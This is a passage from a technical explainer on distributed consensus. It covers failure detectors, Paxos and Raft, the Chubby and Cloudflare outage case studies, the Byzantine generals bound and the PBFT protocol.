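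Aguilera and Toueg found that Ben-Or's algorithm may never finish with a shared coin, although one might expect the coin to make it faster. If f is at least n/3, an adversary who sees the coin can prevent a decision with probability at least 1/2. With three processes, the adversary can reach a situation in which London prefers 0, Madrid prefers 1, and Rome is one round behind with its next preference still open. London and Madrid hear from each other, both send blanks, and London learns the shared coin. The adversary then arranges for Rome to arrive with the opposite value, which gives that value a majority and lets Rome propose it. Madrid's next preference is now open, because it can either toss the coin or adopt Rome's proposal, so the adversary can delay Madrid and repeat the process. This doesn't work with independent coins, because the adversary can't predict Madrid's toss from London's.

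### Failure detectors

In the FLP model, a process has no information about whether another has crashed or is only slow. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) adds a source of such information that may be wrong. Each process has a failure detector, a component that keeps a list of processes it suspects of having crashed. The detector may suspect a working process and later remove it from the list, and different processes may have different lists at the same time.

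Chandra and Toueg define detectors by their completeness, which requires them to notice crashes, and their accuracy, which limits false suspicions. Completeness is strong if every working process eventually suspects every crashed process permanently, and weak if each crashed process is eventually suspected permanently by at least one working process. Strong accuracy means that no process is suspected before it crashes, and weak accuracy means that at least one working process is never suspected. Either accuracy condition may hold from the start or only eventually, so there are eight combinations of completeness and accuracy.

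Completeness alone is useless, because a detector that suspects every process is complete. The difference between strong and weak completeness is unimportant, because processes can regularly send one another their lists of suspects. One correct suspicion then spreads to every process, and a message from a suspected process removes the sender from the recipient's list.

The weakest of the eight combinations, ◇W, has weak completeness and eventual weak accuracy. The diamond stands for "eventually" and W for "weak". After some unknown moment, there must be at least one working process that no other working process suspects. The detector may make mistakes about the rest forever.

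This is enough for consensus if a majority of processes keep working. Chandra and Toueg's algorithm also has leaders that take turns, and it protects a decided value much as locks do. Each process labels its preferred value with the round in which it adopted that value. A new leader collects preferences from a majority and proposes the one with the latest label. Any two majorities share a member, so if an earlier majority accepted a value, the new leader will receive that value and propose it again.

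According to the Harvard lecture notes, the algorithm needs the detector at only one point, when a process waits for the current leader's proposal. Everywhere else, it waits for replies from any majority of processes, and a majority will always respond. If the leader has crashed, the detector's completeness ensures that the wait eventually ends. If the detector wrongly suspects a working leader, the process sends a refusal, and at worst the group loses a round. Eventually a leader whom no working process suspects takes its turn. Every working process waits for that leader's proposal and accepts it, and the leader decides.

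The usual way to build a detector is with timeouts. Each process regularly sends a message to show that it is alive, and the others suspect it if the message is late. When a suspicion proves wrong, they allow that process more time in future. In a partially synchronous system, the timeouts eventually become long enough and the false suspicions stop. In a fully asynchronous system, delays can always outgrow the timeouts. No other method can guarantee ◇W there either, since ◇W would make consensus solvable, contradicting FLP.

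### The weakest detector

Chandra and Toueg's algorithm shows that ◇W is sufficient. In a companion paper with Vassos Hadzilacos, they also proved that the information it provides is necessary. If a failure detector of any kind makes consensus possible in an asynchronous system with a majority of working processes, those processes can run an algorithm that uses its output to produce a detector with the properties of ◇W.

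The result shows exactly what information the FLP model lacks. The processes need every crash to be noticed eventually, and they need one working process that the others eventually stop suspecting. They don't need to know exactly which processes have crashed, and they can keep making some mistakes. Ben-Or's algorithm works without a failure detector because it doesn't guarantee a decision in every run.

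Before failure detectors, theorists examined timing assumptions one at a time. Chandra and Toueg count at least 34 models of partial synchrony in two earlier papers. With failure detectors, a designer can prove an algorithm correct once, using only the detector's completeness and accuracy, and then check whether a particular network can support that detector.

### What each approach costs

All three approaches preserve agreement when conditions are bad, and all three need a majority of working processes to tolerate crashes without permanent timing guarantees. They differ in what the processes need in order to finish:

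| Approach | FLP premise it changes | What a decision requires | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial synchrony | No limits on delay | Delays within a limit for long enough | No decision while delays remain too long |
| Random coins | Deterministic processes and termination in every run | Coins that the adversary cannot predict | Many rounds, or an endless run with probability zero |
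| Failure detectors | No information about crashes | A working leader whom the others trust for long enough | No decision while false suspicions keep interrupting the leaders |

Chandra and Toueg, like Dwork and colleagues, acknowledge that real networks don't meet timing bounds forever. Both groups answer that the bounds only have to hold until the processes decide. This is a reasonable assumption for a network that is usually quiet, but it doesn't guarantee an answer within a second to a bank that needs one. Chandra and Toueg call synchrony assumptions "at best, probabilistic" because heavy or unexpected load can slow the machines at any time.

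Random coins don't depend on timing, and ordinary computers can produce them. But Ben-Or's algorithm still relies on every message to a working process eventually arriving. If a broken link loses messages permanently, a process may wait forever for its n − f answers. Chandra and Toueg's algorithm relies on eventual delivery too. But the version of partial synchrony with an unknown stabilization time allows the network to lose messages until the delays settle.

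Real failures can also be more complicated than crashes. In an example from the Harvard notes, a network loses messages in only one direction, so a process that others believe to be dead may still be able to send, and its mistaken refusals could make a good leader give up. Isis, a toolkit for building fault-tolerant systems, dealt with false suspicions by forcing a suspected process to crash. Its detector then never appeared wrong to the applications, but a healthy process could be lost for being slow.

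A system can also combine the approaches. Aspnes describes a protocol by Aguilera and Toueg that decides quickly if its failure detector works and otherwise uses random coin flips to finish eventually. For practitioners, partial synchrony is perhaps the most useful approach. When Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's paper won the Dijkstra Prize, the citation published by DISC (2007), a conference on distributed computing, said it had given practitioners "the right tool" for building fault-tolerant systems, though that judgement came from within the theory community. The Harvard notes describe the algorithms of Ben-Or and of Chandra and Toueg as impractical because they send so many messages, but identify in both the features on which the practical protocols Paxos and Raft rely.

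## Paxos and Raft: never wrong, sometimes stalled

Paxos is a consensus protocol that Leslie Lamport devised in the late 1980s at Digital Equipment Corporation's Systems Research Center. It works under harsher conditions than the FLP model assumes, because the network may lose or duplicate messages as well as delay them, and processes may crash and later restart. However bad the timing, Paxos never lets two processes learn different decisions. It guarantees a decision only if a majority of processes keep working and messages arrive promptly for long enough. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's partially synchronous protocol makes the same tradeoff, but engineers mostly build on Paxos or on Raft, a later protocol related to it.

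### One decision by five processes

*Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) derives the protocol from simpler ones that fail. If a single process makes the decision, its crash stops everyone. Suppose instead that several processes vote, a majority decides, and each process may accept only the first value it receives. The votes can then split, for example if two of five processes accept one value, two accept another, and the fifth crashes. So a process must be able to accept more than one proposal, and the protocol must prevent later proposals from contradicting a decision already made.

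Paxos does this by numbering proposals. Each process takes its numbers from a separate list, so no two proposals have the same number. A proposer is a process that puts forward a value, and an acceptor is one that votes on it. Usually every process plays both roles.

1. **Prepare.** A proposer picks a number n and sends it to a majority of the acceptors.
2. **Promise.** An acceptor that has not answered a higher number promises to accept no proposal numbered below n. It also reports the highest-numbered proposal it has accepted so far, if there is one.
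3. **Accept.** Once a majority has promised, the proposer sends out proposal n with a value. If any of the answers reported a proposal, the proposer must use the value of the highest-numbered one. Otherwise it may use any value.
4. **Accepted.** Each acceptor accepts the proposal unless it has promised a higher number in the meantime. Once a majority has accepted the same proposal, its value is the decision.

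Suppose the bank keeps its records in London, Madrid, Paris, Rome and Vienna, and must decide which of two withdrawals came first. London is about to propose "London first", and Vienna is about to propose "Madrid first".

| Step | Event | Who answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | London sends prepare 1 | London, Madrid, Paris | Three promises, no earlier proposals |
| 2 | London sends proposal 1, "London first" | London, Madrid, Paris | All three accept, so "London first" is the decision |
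| 3 | London crashes before announcing the decision | | No working process knows that there is one |
| 4 | Vienna sends prepare 2 | Paris, Rome, Vienna | Three promises, and Paris reports proposal 1, "London first" |
| 5 | Vienna sends proposal 2, "London first" | Paris, Rome, Vienna | All three accept, and the decision stands |

Vienna's only information after step 4 is that Paris accepted proposal 1. Two others may have accepted it too, which would make "London first" the decision, or Paris may have been the only one. Vienna cannot distinguish these cases, so the protocol makes it act as if there were a decision.

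### Why a decision cannot change

The safety of Paxos depends on quorums, sets of processes large enough that any two quorums share a member. With five processes, any three form a quorum, since two groups of three must overlap.

Suppose a majority has accepted proposal m with value v. Any proposer with a higher number n needs promises from a majority, and at least one process belongs to both majorities. That process must have accepted m before it promised n, because the promise would have forbidden it to accept m afterwards. It therefore reports m or a higher-numbered proposal when it promises n. If every proposal numbered between m and n also has value v, the highest-numbered proposal reported has value v, and proposal n must have it too. By induction, every proposal numbered above m has value v.

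Paxos needs the promise because messages can arrive late. Suppose that in step 2 only London and Madrid receive proposal 1 in time, and the copy for Paris is delayed. When Vienna sends prepare 2, Paris, Rome and Vienna have no accepted proposal to report, so Vienna is free to propose "Madrid first", and all three accept. If Paris then accepted the delayed message, "London first" would also have a majority and the bank would have two decisions. Paris refuses it because it has promised to ignore anything numbered below 2.

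This argument does not depend on timing. A process can also ignore any message without endangering agreement, so losing messages doesn't endanger it either. However, an acceptor must not lose its record of promises and acceptances when it restarts, so it writes each one to permanent storage before sending it.

### How proposers block one another

The rule that protects a decision can also stop the processes from reaching one. London sends prepare 1 and receives its promises. Before London's proposal arrives, Vienna sends prepare 2, and the acceptors promise to ignore anything lower. They then refuse proposal 1, so London tries again with prepare 3. If that arrives before proposal 2, the acceptors refuse Vienna's proposal too, and Vienna sends prepare 4. If this timing keeps repeating, no process ever decides, even though all five are working and every message arrives. FLP shows that some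 endless run like this is unavoidable, and in Paxos it is easy to find.

The remedy is to let only one process make proposals. Lamport (1998), in *The Part-Time Parliament*, presents the protocol as the lost procedure of a parliament on the Greek island of Paxos, whose legislators and messengers wander in and out of the chamber. He suggests a simple method for choosing a leader. Each legislator regularly sends his name to all the others, and considers himself president if he has received no alphabetically later name for a certain time. In the bank, the president would be Vienna, or Rome if Vienna stopped sending its name.

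Paxos doesn't need the processes to agree at every moment on who the leader is, so it can use a leader without first solving the problem it is meant to solve. If Rome wrongly concludes that Vienna has crashed, both make proposals and may hold each other up, but the quorums still prevent two different decisions. The method for choosing a leader only has to work eventually, when the network is calm.

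Lamport calculates how long conditions must stay calm for the islanders to reach a decision. A messenger takes up to 4 minutes to deliver a message and a legislator takes up to 7 minutes to act, so a president can expect an answer within 22 minutes (7 + 4 + 7 + 4). If he doesn't get one, he starts again with a new number. Once there is a single president and a majority stays in the chamber, everyone present has the decision in writing within 99 minutes. Computers do the same with much shorter timeouts.

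### From one decision to a log

A bank has to order a whole series of transactions. Usually, each computer keeps a numbered list of commands, called a log, and carries them out in order. If the computers have identical logs and start from the same balances, they end with the same balances. The computers run a separate instance of Paxos for each position in the log.

The protocol needs fewer messages than these steps suggest, because a proposer doesn't need a value until step 3. A new leader can therefore send one prepare message that covers all future positions. After that, each transaction takes only one exchange of proposals and acceptances, plus an announcement of the result. A new leader may also find gaps, for example if it learns of command 126 but not command 125. It fills them with commands that do nothing, so that new transactions don't end up in old positions.

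Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published Raft in 2014 as a protocol designed to be easier to understand than Paxos. Raft also relies on majorities and numbered leaders, but it builds the log into the protocol and gives the leader more authority. A process that hasn't heard from the leader for a while raises the leader number, called a term, and asks the others for their votes. Each process has one vote per term, and a candidate that wins a majority becomes leader.

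In Paxos, any process can become leader and then learn from the promises which values it must repeat. But in Raft, a process votes only for a candidate whose log is at least as up to date as its own. Every decided entry is in the logs of a majority, so at least one voter in any winning majority has it and would have refused a candidate without it. The winner therefore holds every decided entry. Entries pass only from the leader to the other processes, and Raft logs have no gaps to fill.

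Raft also makes each process choose its timeout at random, so that two processes seldom become candidates at the same moment and tie the election. This is a more modest use of randomness than Ben-Or's, because the leader's messages must still arrive before the timeouts run out.

### Did FLP shape Paxos?

Paxos gives up exactly what FLP requires a safe protocol to give up, but by Lamport's own account of *The Part-Time Parliament* (1998), it grew out of his doubts about a fault-tolerant file system called Echo, not out of the theorem. His colleagues, who had built Echo, claimed that it would stay consistent despite any number of non-Byzantine faults and would make progress whenever a majority of its processors worked. It was simple when nothing went wrong, but handled failures with a complicated algorithm that covered every case they could think of. Lamport decided that their goal was impossible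 and set out to prove it, but writes that "instead, I discovered the Paxos algorithm."

The published paper has the same story in a footnote about the island's mathematicians, who found their theorems while trying to prove that no satisfactory protocol could exist. The conditions that guarantee agreement came first, and the protocol was derived from them. Lynch and her colleagues had found their mutual exclusion algorithm in much the same way.

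Lamport arrived at Paxos while trying to prove an impossibility theorem other than FLP. FLP did not rule out Echo's goals, provided that "working" processors are ones that respond within some time limit. Lamport's account doesn't mention FLP, but this is only weak evidence that FLP didn't influence him, since Lamport (2024), in *My Writings*, warns that his memory is unreliable and that what he most often forgets is other people's work that influenced him.

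The 1998 paper uses FLP to justify its timers. Lamport writes that the islanders realised any protocol ensuring progress must measure the passage of time, and a footnote citing Fischer, Lynch and Paterson adds that a rigorous proof took many more centuries. That claim about time is too strong, because Ben-Or's protocol makes progress without clocks. In the 2001 version, Lamport writes more carefully that a reliable way of electing a proposer "must use either randomness or real time".

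The paper compares Paxos with Lamport's earlier algorithms for keeping copies of a system identical. Those algorithms guaranteed an answer within a fixed time, but the copies could diverge if more than a chosen number of processes failed. Paxos keeps the copies consistent despite any number of crashes, but does not guarantee an answer within a fixed time. Lamport recommended it for systems with "modest reliability requirements" that don't justify the cost of a real-time design.

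Several people well placed to see the connection between Paxos and the theory missed it. Lamport sent *The Part-Time Parliament*, his paper on Paxos, to colleagues including Nancy Lynch, Vassos Hadzilacos and the database researcher Phil Bernstein. A couple of months later he asked them whether a distributed database could survive the failure of any number of its processes without losing consistency, and resume work once more than half had recovered. None of them connected the question with his paper. The first version is dated September 1989, and Lamport submitted the paper to a journal in 1990. All three referees found it mildly interesting but not very important, and wanted the Greek story removed. He put it aside for several years. He blames the jokes for the paper's reception, which may be fair, because readers had to find the algorithm in a parable with names in a made-up Greek dialect.

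Ed Lee and Chandu Thekkath, at the same research center, were building Petal, a distributed storage system, and wanted its operations to complete correctly when servers failed. They had studied three-phase commit, an earlier protocol for database transactions, in a textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Nathan Goodman, but found it hard to understand and gave up. A colleague then told them about Lamport's protocol. Thekkath recalls that it had all the properties they wanted, and believes Petal was the first system to implement it. A year later they used it again for the locks in Frangipani, a file system.

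Butler Lampson, who had apparently suggested the question behind FLP to Fischer, saw the value of Paxos at once and interested Lynch in it. In *How to Build a Highly Available System Using Consensus*, Lampson (1996) called it the most fault-tolerant way to reach consensus without real-time guarantees. Four years later, De Prisco, Lampson and Lynch (2000) still wrote in *Revisiting the PAXOS algorithm* that it seemed practical but "not widely known or understood".

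Brian Oki and Barbara Liskov at MIT had published essentially the same protocol in 1988, under the name Viewstamped Replication. They came to it from databases, where one primary copy commonly handled all updates and passed them on to backups. The hard part is replacing a primary that seems to have failed, without losing updates or ending up with two primaries. Oki and Liskov numbered the successive arrangements of primary and backups, which they called views, and required a majority of processes to take part in each change of view. Each update also had to reach a majority, so every new view included at least one process that had received it.

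Both protocols appeared after FLP, and the theorem may have affected what their inventors thought worth attempting. But one began with a database problem, and the other with a mistaken suspicion that its goal was impossible. In the published work on Paxos, FLP mainly explains why the protocol needs a timer and why no improvement will remove the timer without replacing it with something else.

### Chubby

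By the mid-2000s, Google was using Paxos in Chubby, a service that other programs use to choose a leader and store small amounts of important data. Burrows (2006), in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, calls Chubby an engineering effort rather than research. He says that every working protocol for asynchronous consensus his team had encountered had Paxos at its core, including Viewstamped Replication, which he describes as the same protocol as Paxos.

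Before Chubby, most distributed systems at Google used improvised methods to choose a leader if having two would do no harm. Where two leaders could cause harm, the systems waited for a human operator, and Chubby's consensus protocol made that wait unnecessary.

Burrows writes that Paxos maintains safety without timing assumptions, that clocks must be added for liveness, and that "this overcomes the impossibility result" of FLP. He is right about what safety and liveness each require, but "overcomes" slightly overstates the case. Chubby's clocks help only when the network delivers messages within the timeouts, which the FLP model does not assume.

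Chubby also uses clocks in a way that affects safety. Five computers, called replicas, each hold a copy of the data. They elect one of themselves as master and promise not to elect another for a few seconds, a period called a lease. During the lease, the master can answer read requests alone because no other master can exist. This makes reading much faster, but it relies on the clocks running at nearly the same speed. If the master's clock ran too slowly, it could go on answering with old data after the others had elected a successor. Paxos would still be safe, but Chubby would have given Google's programs a wrong answer.

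Burrows's team recorded 61 Chubby outages in a total of 700 days of operation across a sample of installations, or about one every eleven or twelve days for each installation. Fifty-two of them lasted less than 30 seconds, which hardly affected most applications. Network maintenance caused four of the other nine, suspected connection problems two, software errors two and overload one. A new master usually took over within a few seconds, though some elections took as long as 30 seconds.

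These pauses were short, but programmers tended to treat Chubby as if it never paused. One team built a system of hundreds of machines that began a recovery lasting tens of minutes whenever Chubby elected a new master. Many others wrote programs that crashed when notified that the master had changed. Google began to review how teams planned to use the service and supplied software that shielded them from its outages.

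Chubby also lost data six times in a few dozen years of combined operation. Errors in the database software caused four of these losses, and operators caused the other two while installing upgrades meant to avoid those errors. The proof that Paxos is safe covers only the protocol, not the database software or its operators.

### Six minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, suffered a longer stall on 2 November 2020. Lianza and Snook, in *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, trace it to a network switch that began to fail at 14:43. The switch kept working partially and dropped some of its traffic. If it had stopped completely, all its traffic would have gone through a second switch.

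One of the servers behind it belonged to a group of three that ran etcd, a database that uses Raft to keep its copies identical. Server 3 was the leader. Server 1 could no longer reach it, but both could still reach server 2:

| Connection | State |
|---|---|
| Server 1 and server 2 | working |
| Server 2 and server 3 (the leader) | working |
| Server 1 and server 3 (the leader) | failing |

Server 1 received no messages from the leader, so it treated the leader as crashed and started an election. It voted for itself, while server 2 voted for server 3. The election didn't produce a leader that server 1 could reach, so server 1 kept starting new ones. Raft accepts no new entries during an election, so nobody could write to the database until the switch recovered by itself, six minutes after it began to fail.

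No server had crashed, and servers 2 and 3, a majority, could communicate the whole time. Server 2 could reach both of the others, so it would have made a good leader. Chandra and Toueg's ◇W detector requires such a process, one that no working process has reason to suspect. But in Raft, a server becomes a candidate when it stops hearing from a leader, and being well connected gives it no advantage.

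A stall can last much longer in practice than it would if delays were random. For example, a half-broken switch keeps interfering with the same connection, so every election can fail for the same reason.

A known addition to Raft handles this case by having a server ask the others whether they would vote for it before it raises the term. They refuse if they are still hearing from a leader. Server 2 would have refused server 1, and servers 2 and 3 could have carried on. Other combinations of broken connections can still stall Raft.

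Customers felt the effects for far longer than six minutes. Two database clusters relied on etcd to report that their main copies were healthy. When they couldn't write to it, an automatic system promoted replacements without losing any data. But a defect in that system forced it to rebuild all the other copies, and one of the databases, which checked logins, couldn't handle the load without them. Cloudflare's API and control panel were impaired for six hours and 33 minutes. At worst, a quarter of API requests failed and the control panel was 80 times slower than normal.

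Lianza and Snook first called the switch's behaviour a Byzantine fault because it gave the servers conflicting views of the system. After readers objected, they added a postscript accepting that it was an omission fault, which a group of servers can tolerate without a protocol designed for Byzantine faults.

### Doing without timeouts

In *Introducing Meerkat* (2026), Cloudflare researchers Larisch, Halley and Leite describe a system meant to avoid such stalls. They report that the company has had several incidents in which a consensus system lost its leader, and they put much of the blame on timeouts. If a timeout is shorter than the time a message takes to cross the network, processes keep replacing a healthy leader. If it is too long, the whole group waits for a failed one. Cloudflare has more than 330 data centers around the world, and the delays between them vary so much that its engineers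 have struggled to find a good value.

Meerkat uses QuePaxa, a protocol that Pasindu Tennage, Cristina Băsescu and colleagues published in 2023. Any process can propose an entry for the log at any time. QuePaxa gives competing proposals random priorities, and the processes work together to settle on one, so proposers don't block each other as they can in Paxos. Like Ben-Or's protocol, it gets around FLP by random choice, and a badly chosen timeout can't stop it. It has a leader only for speed. The leader usually settles an entry in one round trip to a majority, while any other process needs three or more.

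QuePaxa thus replaces the large number of messages that randomized consensus used to require with a few extra round trips when the leader is missing. Larisch and colleagues cite tests by its inventors in which it handled about ten times as many requests as Raft and a common form of Paxos while an adversary disrupted the network. In their own trials, which used up to 50 replicas around the world, Larisch and colleagues report that leaders failed constantly without any increase in errors. The company had not yet put the system into production when it reported these results, and the researchers were still preparing a paper for peer review.

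Meerkat cannot avoid needing a majority, and a round trip between continents takes noticeable time under any protocol. Its developers don't recommend it for general-purpose databases. They intend it for small pieces of data that rarely change but must always be consistent, such as which copy of a database may currently accept writes.

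## Byzantine faults: the one-third bound and the protocols that meet it

Paxos relies on servers to report correctly what they have accepted. If the Paris server accepts "London first" and later reports that it didn't, a new leader may get "Madrid first" chosen, leaving the bank with two decisions. A Byzantine fault can cause this, though crashes, delays and lost messages cannot. Researchers designing computers to fly airliners were the first to work out how to tolerate such faults.

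### Three flight computers and a vote

When it became clear that computers would fly commercial aircraft, NASA began to fund research on making the computers reliable enough. One of the projects was SIFT, a fault-tolerant flight computer designed at SRI International, a research institute in California. Lamport, who joined SRI in 1977, recalls that people then generally assumed three processors were enough to tolerate a fault in one of them. All three would run the same computation, and a vote would mask a wrong answer.

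The vote works only if the working computers start from the same data. Suppose computer A measures the airspeed as 250 knots and computer B measures it as 254. Computer C is faulty and reports 240 to A but 260 to B. To be safe, each computer uses the middle of the three values, which is 250 for A and 254 for B. Both are working correctly, but their results no longer match, and a vote can't show which computer is at fault.

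*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) turned this into a general problem. Each processor has a private value, and all the working processors must end up with the same list of everyone's values, with correct entries for the working processors. Lamport gives most of the credit to his colleagues. The team on SIFT, an engineering project, had formulated the problem before he arrived. Robert Shostak solved it for four processors and proved the impossibility result, which contradicted what engineers had assumed, and Marshall Pease found the solution for larger numbers.

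Lamport added the generals later because he thought the problem deserved more attention and had noticed that other problems gained it through a good story. He borrowed them from the Two Generals problem and first made them Albanian, but changed their nationality after a colleague, Jack Goldberg, pointed out that Albanians outside Albania might object.

### The ring of six

In the generals' version, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, which must be the commander's if he is loyal. Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) that with unsigned messages this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so with f traitors there must be at least 3f + 1 generals.

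Slides from Imperial College London show how three generals can fail to agree when one is a traitor. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but the second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first, "He said retreat." The first lieutenant must obey the loyal commander and attack. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He orders the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat, and the second truthfully tells the first, "He said retreat." The first lieutenant has received the same messages as before, so he attacks again. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant follows the order he received and retreats.

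This doesn't rule out a longer exchange of messages. Some proofs do, and Lynch prefers one she found with Fischer and Michael Merritt. It concerns consensus on 0 or 1, where if all working processes start with the same value, they must decide on it.

Suppose three programs, A, B and C, could do this despite one Byzantine fault. Take two copies of each and connect them in a ring, in the order A₀, B₀, C₀, A₁, B₁, C₁ and back to A₀. Every copy has the two neighbors it expects, one running each of the other programs, so it can't tell that it isn't in a group of three. The copies marked 0 start with 0 and those marked 1 start with 1. No copy is faulty, and the ring as a whole doesn't have to do anything in particular. But each pair of neighbors sees exactly what it would see in some group of three with one faulty member:

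| Neighbors in the ring | What they would see in a group of three | Their starting values | Their decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₀ and B₀ | A faulty C that acts like C₁ towards A and like C₀ towards B | 0 and 0 | both 0 |
| B₁ and C₁ | A faulty A that acts like A₁ towards B and like A₀ towards C | 1 and 1 | both 1 |
| C₁ and A₀ | A faulty B that acts like B₁ towards C and like B₀ towards A | 1 and 0 | the same |

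The first two rows make A₀ decide on 0 and C₁ on 1, but the third requires them to agree. The three programs therefore cannot exist.

The same result rules out larger groups in which a third of the processes may be faulty. If six processes could tolerate two faults, three computers could tolerate one by running two processes each, since one faulty computer would corrupt only two processes. This would contradict the result for three.

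Randomization avoids the FLP impossibility but not this bound. Lynch cites a proof by Karlin and Yao that with too few processes, a randomized algorithm succeeds with probability at most 2/3. Three computers also can't keep their clocks synchronized if one is faulty. Danny Dolev, Joseph Halpern and Ray Strong had proved this, but Lynch couldn't follow their argument. She reworked it for her students using a long ring of clocks that ran at slightly different speeds, which led to the general method.

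### What a fourth computer makes possible

With four computers, two rounds of messages are enough. In the first round, one computer sends its airspeed reading to the other three. In the second, those three exchange the values they received, and each adopts the majority value of its three reports, or an agreed default if all three differ. If the sender works, at most one of the others is faulty, so each working recipient has at least two correct reports. If the sender is faulty, all three recipients work and have the same three reports, so they reach the same result.

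This assumes that every computer can reach every other directly. Otherwise, Lynch reports, the network needs a connectivity of at least 2f + 1, meaning that at least 2f + 1 processes would have to be removed to split it. For one fault, a message can then travel by three separate routes, and a faulty process can corrupt only one of the copies. With only two routes, the recipient might get two different versions and have no way to choose between them.

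The number of rounds also has a lower limit. When Lynch first read Lamport's manuscript, she thought his algorithms ran too long because they took f + 1 rounds. She and Fischer spent several days looking for a faster one and ended up proving that none exists.

For two faults, Lynch and Fischer had to show that two rounds are too few. After two rounds, a process has at most a table of the values each process sent it and the values the others reported receiving. If the table contains only 0s, the process must decide on 0, and if it contains only 1s, on 1. Lynch and Fischer changed the 0s to 1s one at a time. At each step, two faulty processes can give one working process the table from before the change and another the table from after it. These two must make the same decision, so every table in the sequence must lead to the same decision. This is impossible because the first table requires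 0 and the last requires 1.

Later proofs extended the limit to signed messages and even to crashes. The extra rounds are therefore not the price of tolerating lies.

### Signed messages

Signatures remove the one-third bound if messages arrive on time. In the first row of the ring table, the faulty C has to behave as if it were talking to a copy of A that started with 1, but the real A started with 0. If A signs its messages, C can't forge the ones it needs, and the proof fails.

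With signatures, three generals can reach agreement despite one traitor. If a treacherous commander sends different orders, the lieutenants show each other his signed messages, see that he is a traitor and follow a default order. A treacherous lieutenant can't forge an order from a loyal commander. To tolerate f traitors, each lieutenant signs every new order he sees and passes it on, and an order that arrives in round f + 1 counts only if f + 1 generals have signed it. At least one of those signers is loyal and has already sent the order to everyone.

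Lamport and colleagues showed that this works however many generals are traitors. A flight computer still needs a working majority, because the motor that moves a wing flap must choose between conflicting commands. Lamport gives the requirement as 2f + 1 processors to tolerate f faults, or three processors for one fault.

Lamport complains that most people have misunderstood this part of the work. In an aircraft, a signature only has to withstand random failures, not deliberate forgery, so a simple code is enough. But designers take "signature" to mean the cryptographic kind, decide that it is impractical, and use 3f + 1 processors when 2f + 1 would do.

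### PBFT

Signatures no longer reduce the number of processes needed when messages can be arbitrarily late, as Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer had shown for partially synchronous systems. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) explain why with a counting argument. If f of the n processes are faulty, they may never answer, so a process has to proceed after n − f answers. But the f processes that have not answered may only be slow, and then all f faulty processes may be among those that answered. The n − 2f answers from non-faulty processes must still outnumber the f from faulty ones, so n must be at least 3f + 1.

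Their protocol, known as PBFT, was meant for services on the internet, where attackers can interfere with timing. Two earlier systems, Rampart and SecureRing, expelled any replica that seemed faulty. An attacker who controlled one replica could leave it behaving normally and slow down the good ones until the group had expelled so many that faulty replicas made up more than a third of those left. Slowing a computer down is usually easier than breaking into it, so a system is easier to attack if its safety depends on timing.

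PBFT therefore uses timing only for liveness. Castro and Liskov cite FLP to explain why it needs timing at all: the algorithm "must rely on synchrony to provide liveness", because otherwise it would solve a problem that FLP proved unsolvable. So they promise liveness only if delays do not grow faster than the protocol's timeouts indefinitely. They also cite a proof that 3f + 1 replicas is the minimum, which is the number PBFT uses.

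The conclusion of *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* loosely calls PBFT the first algorithm of its kind to work correctly in an asynchronous system. The journal version claims only that it is the first to be safe in such a system, which is accurate.

Liskov describes PBFT as an extension of Viewstamped Replication, her earlier protocol for crash faults. Suppose the bank has four replicas, in London, Madrid, Paris and Rome, and one may be Byzantine. London is the leader. A customer's computer sends it a request, and the replicas go through three phases:

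1. **Pre-prepare.** London gives the request a number, say 125, and sends it to the others.
2. **Prepare.** Each of the others checks that it hasn't accepted a different request as number 125 from this leader, and then tells everyone that it accepts this one. A replica is "prepared" when it has London's message and two matching acceptances from other cities, which may include its own.
3. **Commit.** Each prepared replica tells everyone so. A replica that has three such messages, including its own, carries out the request once it has carried out all the earlier ones.

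The customer's computer waits for two identical replies, because at least one of them must come from a working replica.

Suppose London is faulty and sends "London first" to Madrid but "Madrid first" to Paris, both as number 125. Each version needs the support of three of the four replicas. Any two groups of three share at least two members, and only one of those can be faulty. For both versions to succeed, the other would have to accept two different requests under the same number, which a working replica never does. With only three replicas, the bank could wait for just two, since one might be silent. London and Madrid could then settle on one order while London and Paris settled on the other. In general, if at most f replicas are faulty, quorums of 2f + 1 out of 3f + 1 share at least f + 1 members, so at least one shared member works.

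The commit phase is necessary because Madrid may be the only replica with evidence that the request is prepared. If it carried out the request at once and then lost its connection, the others might give number 125 to a different request under a new leader. After three commit messages, at least two working replicas have the evidence. A new leader must collect reports from three replicas, which will include at least one of those two.

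### Replacing a faulty leader

If London does nothing, the other replicas time out, stop accepting its messages, and send every replica a request to switch to the next leader, Madrid. The order of leaders is fixed, so at most f faulty leaders can come in a row. A single faulty replica can't force a change, since at least f + 1 replicas must request it.

A new leader in Paxos can believe what the other replicas report, but in PBFT each replica has to prove its report with signatures, as the Harvard lecture notes explain. A replica that claims to have prepared request 125 includes the signed messages that made it prepared. Madrid, the new leader, collects reports from three replicas, proposes the prepared requests again under their old numbers, and sends the reports to everyone. The other replicas use the reports to work out what Madrid should have proposed, and they reject anything else.

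If Madrid also fails to make progress, the replicas wait twice as long before replacing it, and they double the wait again for each leader after that. A working leader eventually gets enough time, unless message delays keep growing faster than the waits. Castro and Liskov sketched a proof of this in 1999, but theorists took more than twenty years to publish what they believed was the first rigorous liveness proof for the core of PBFT.

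### What it cost

To show that the protocol was practical, Castro and Liskov used it to build a file server with four replicas. They compared it with the standard file server on the same workstations and with a version of their own server that had no replication:

| Test | PBFT | Own server without replication | Standard file server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request that does nothing | 3.35 ms | 0.82 ms | not tested |
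| The same, marked as read-only | 1.62 ms | 0.82 ms | not tested |
| A simulated programming job | 64.48 s | 51.07 s | 62.52 s |

"Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance" reports that PBFT was 26% slower than the paper's own unreplicated server, which is a better measure of the protocol's overhead than the 3% given in the abstract. The 3% comes from a comparison with the standard server, which writes changes to disk before it replies, while PBFT relies on copies on several machines. An overhead of 26% is still small, and far below that of Rampart, which the paper estimated to be more than ten times slower.

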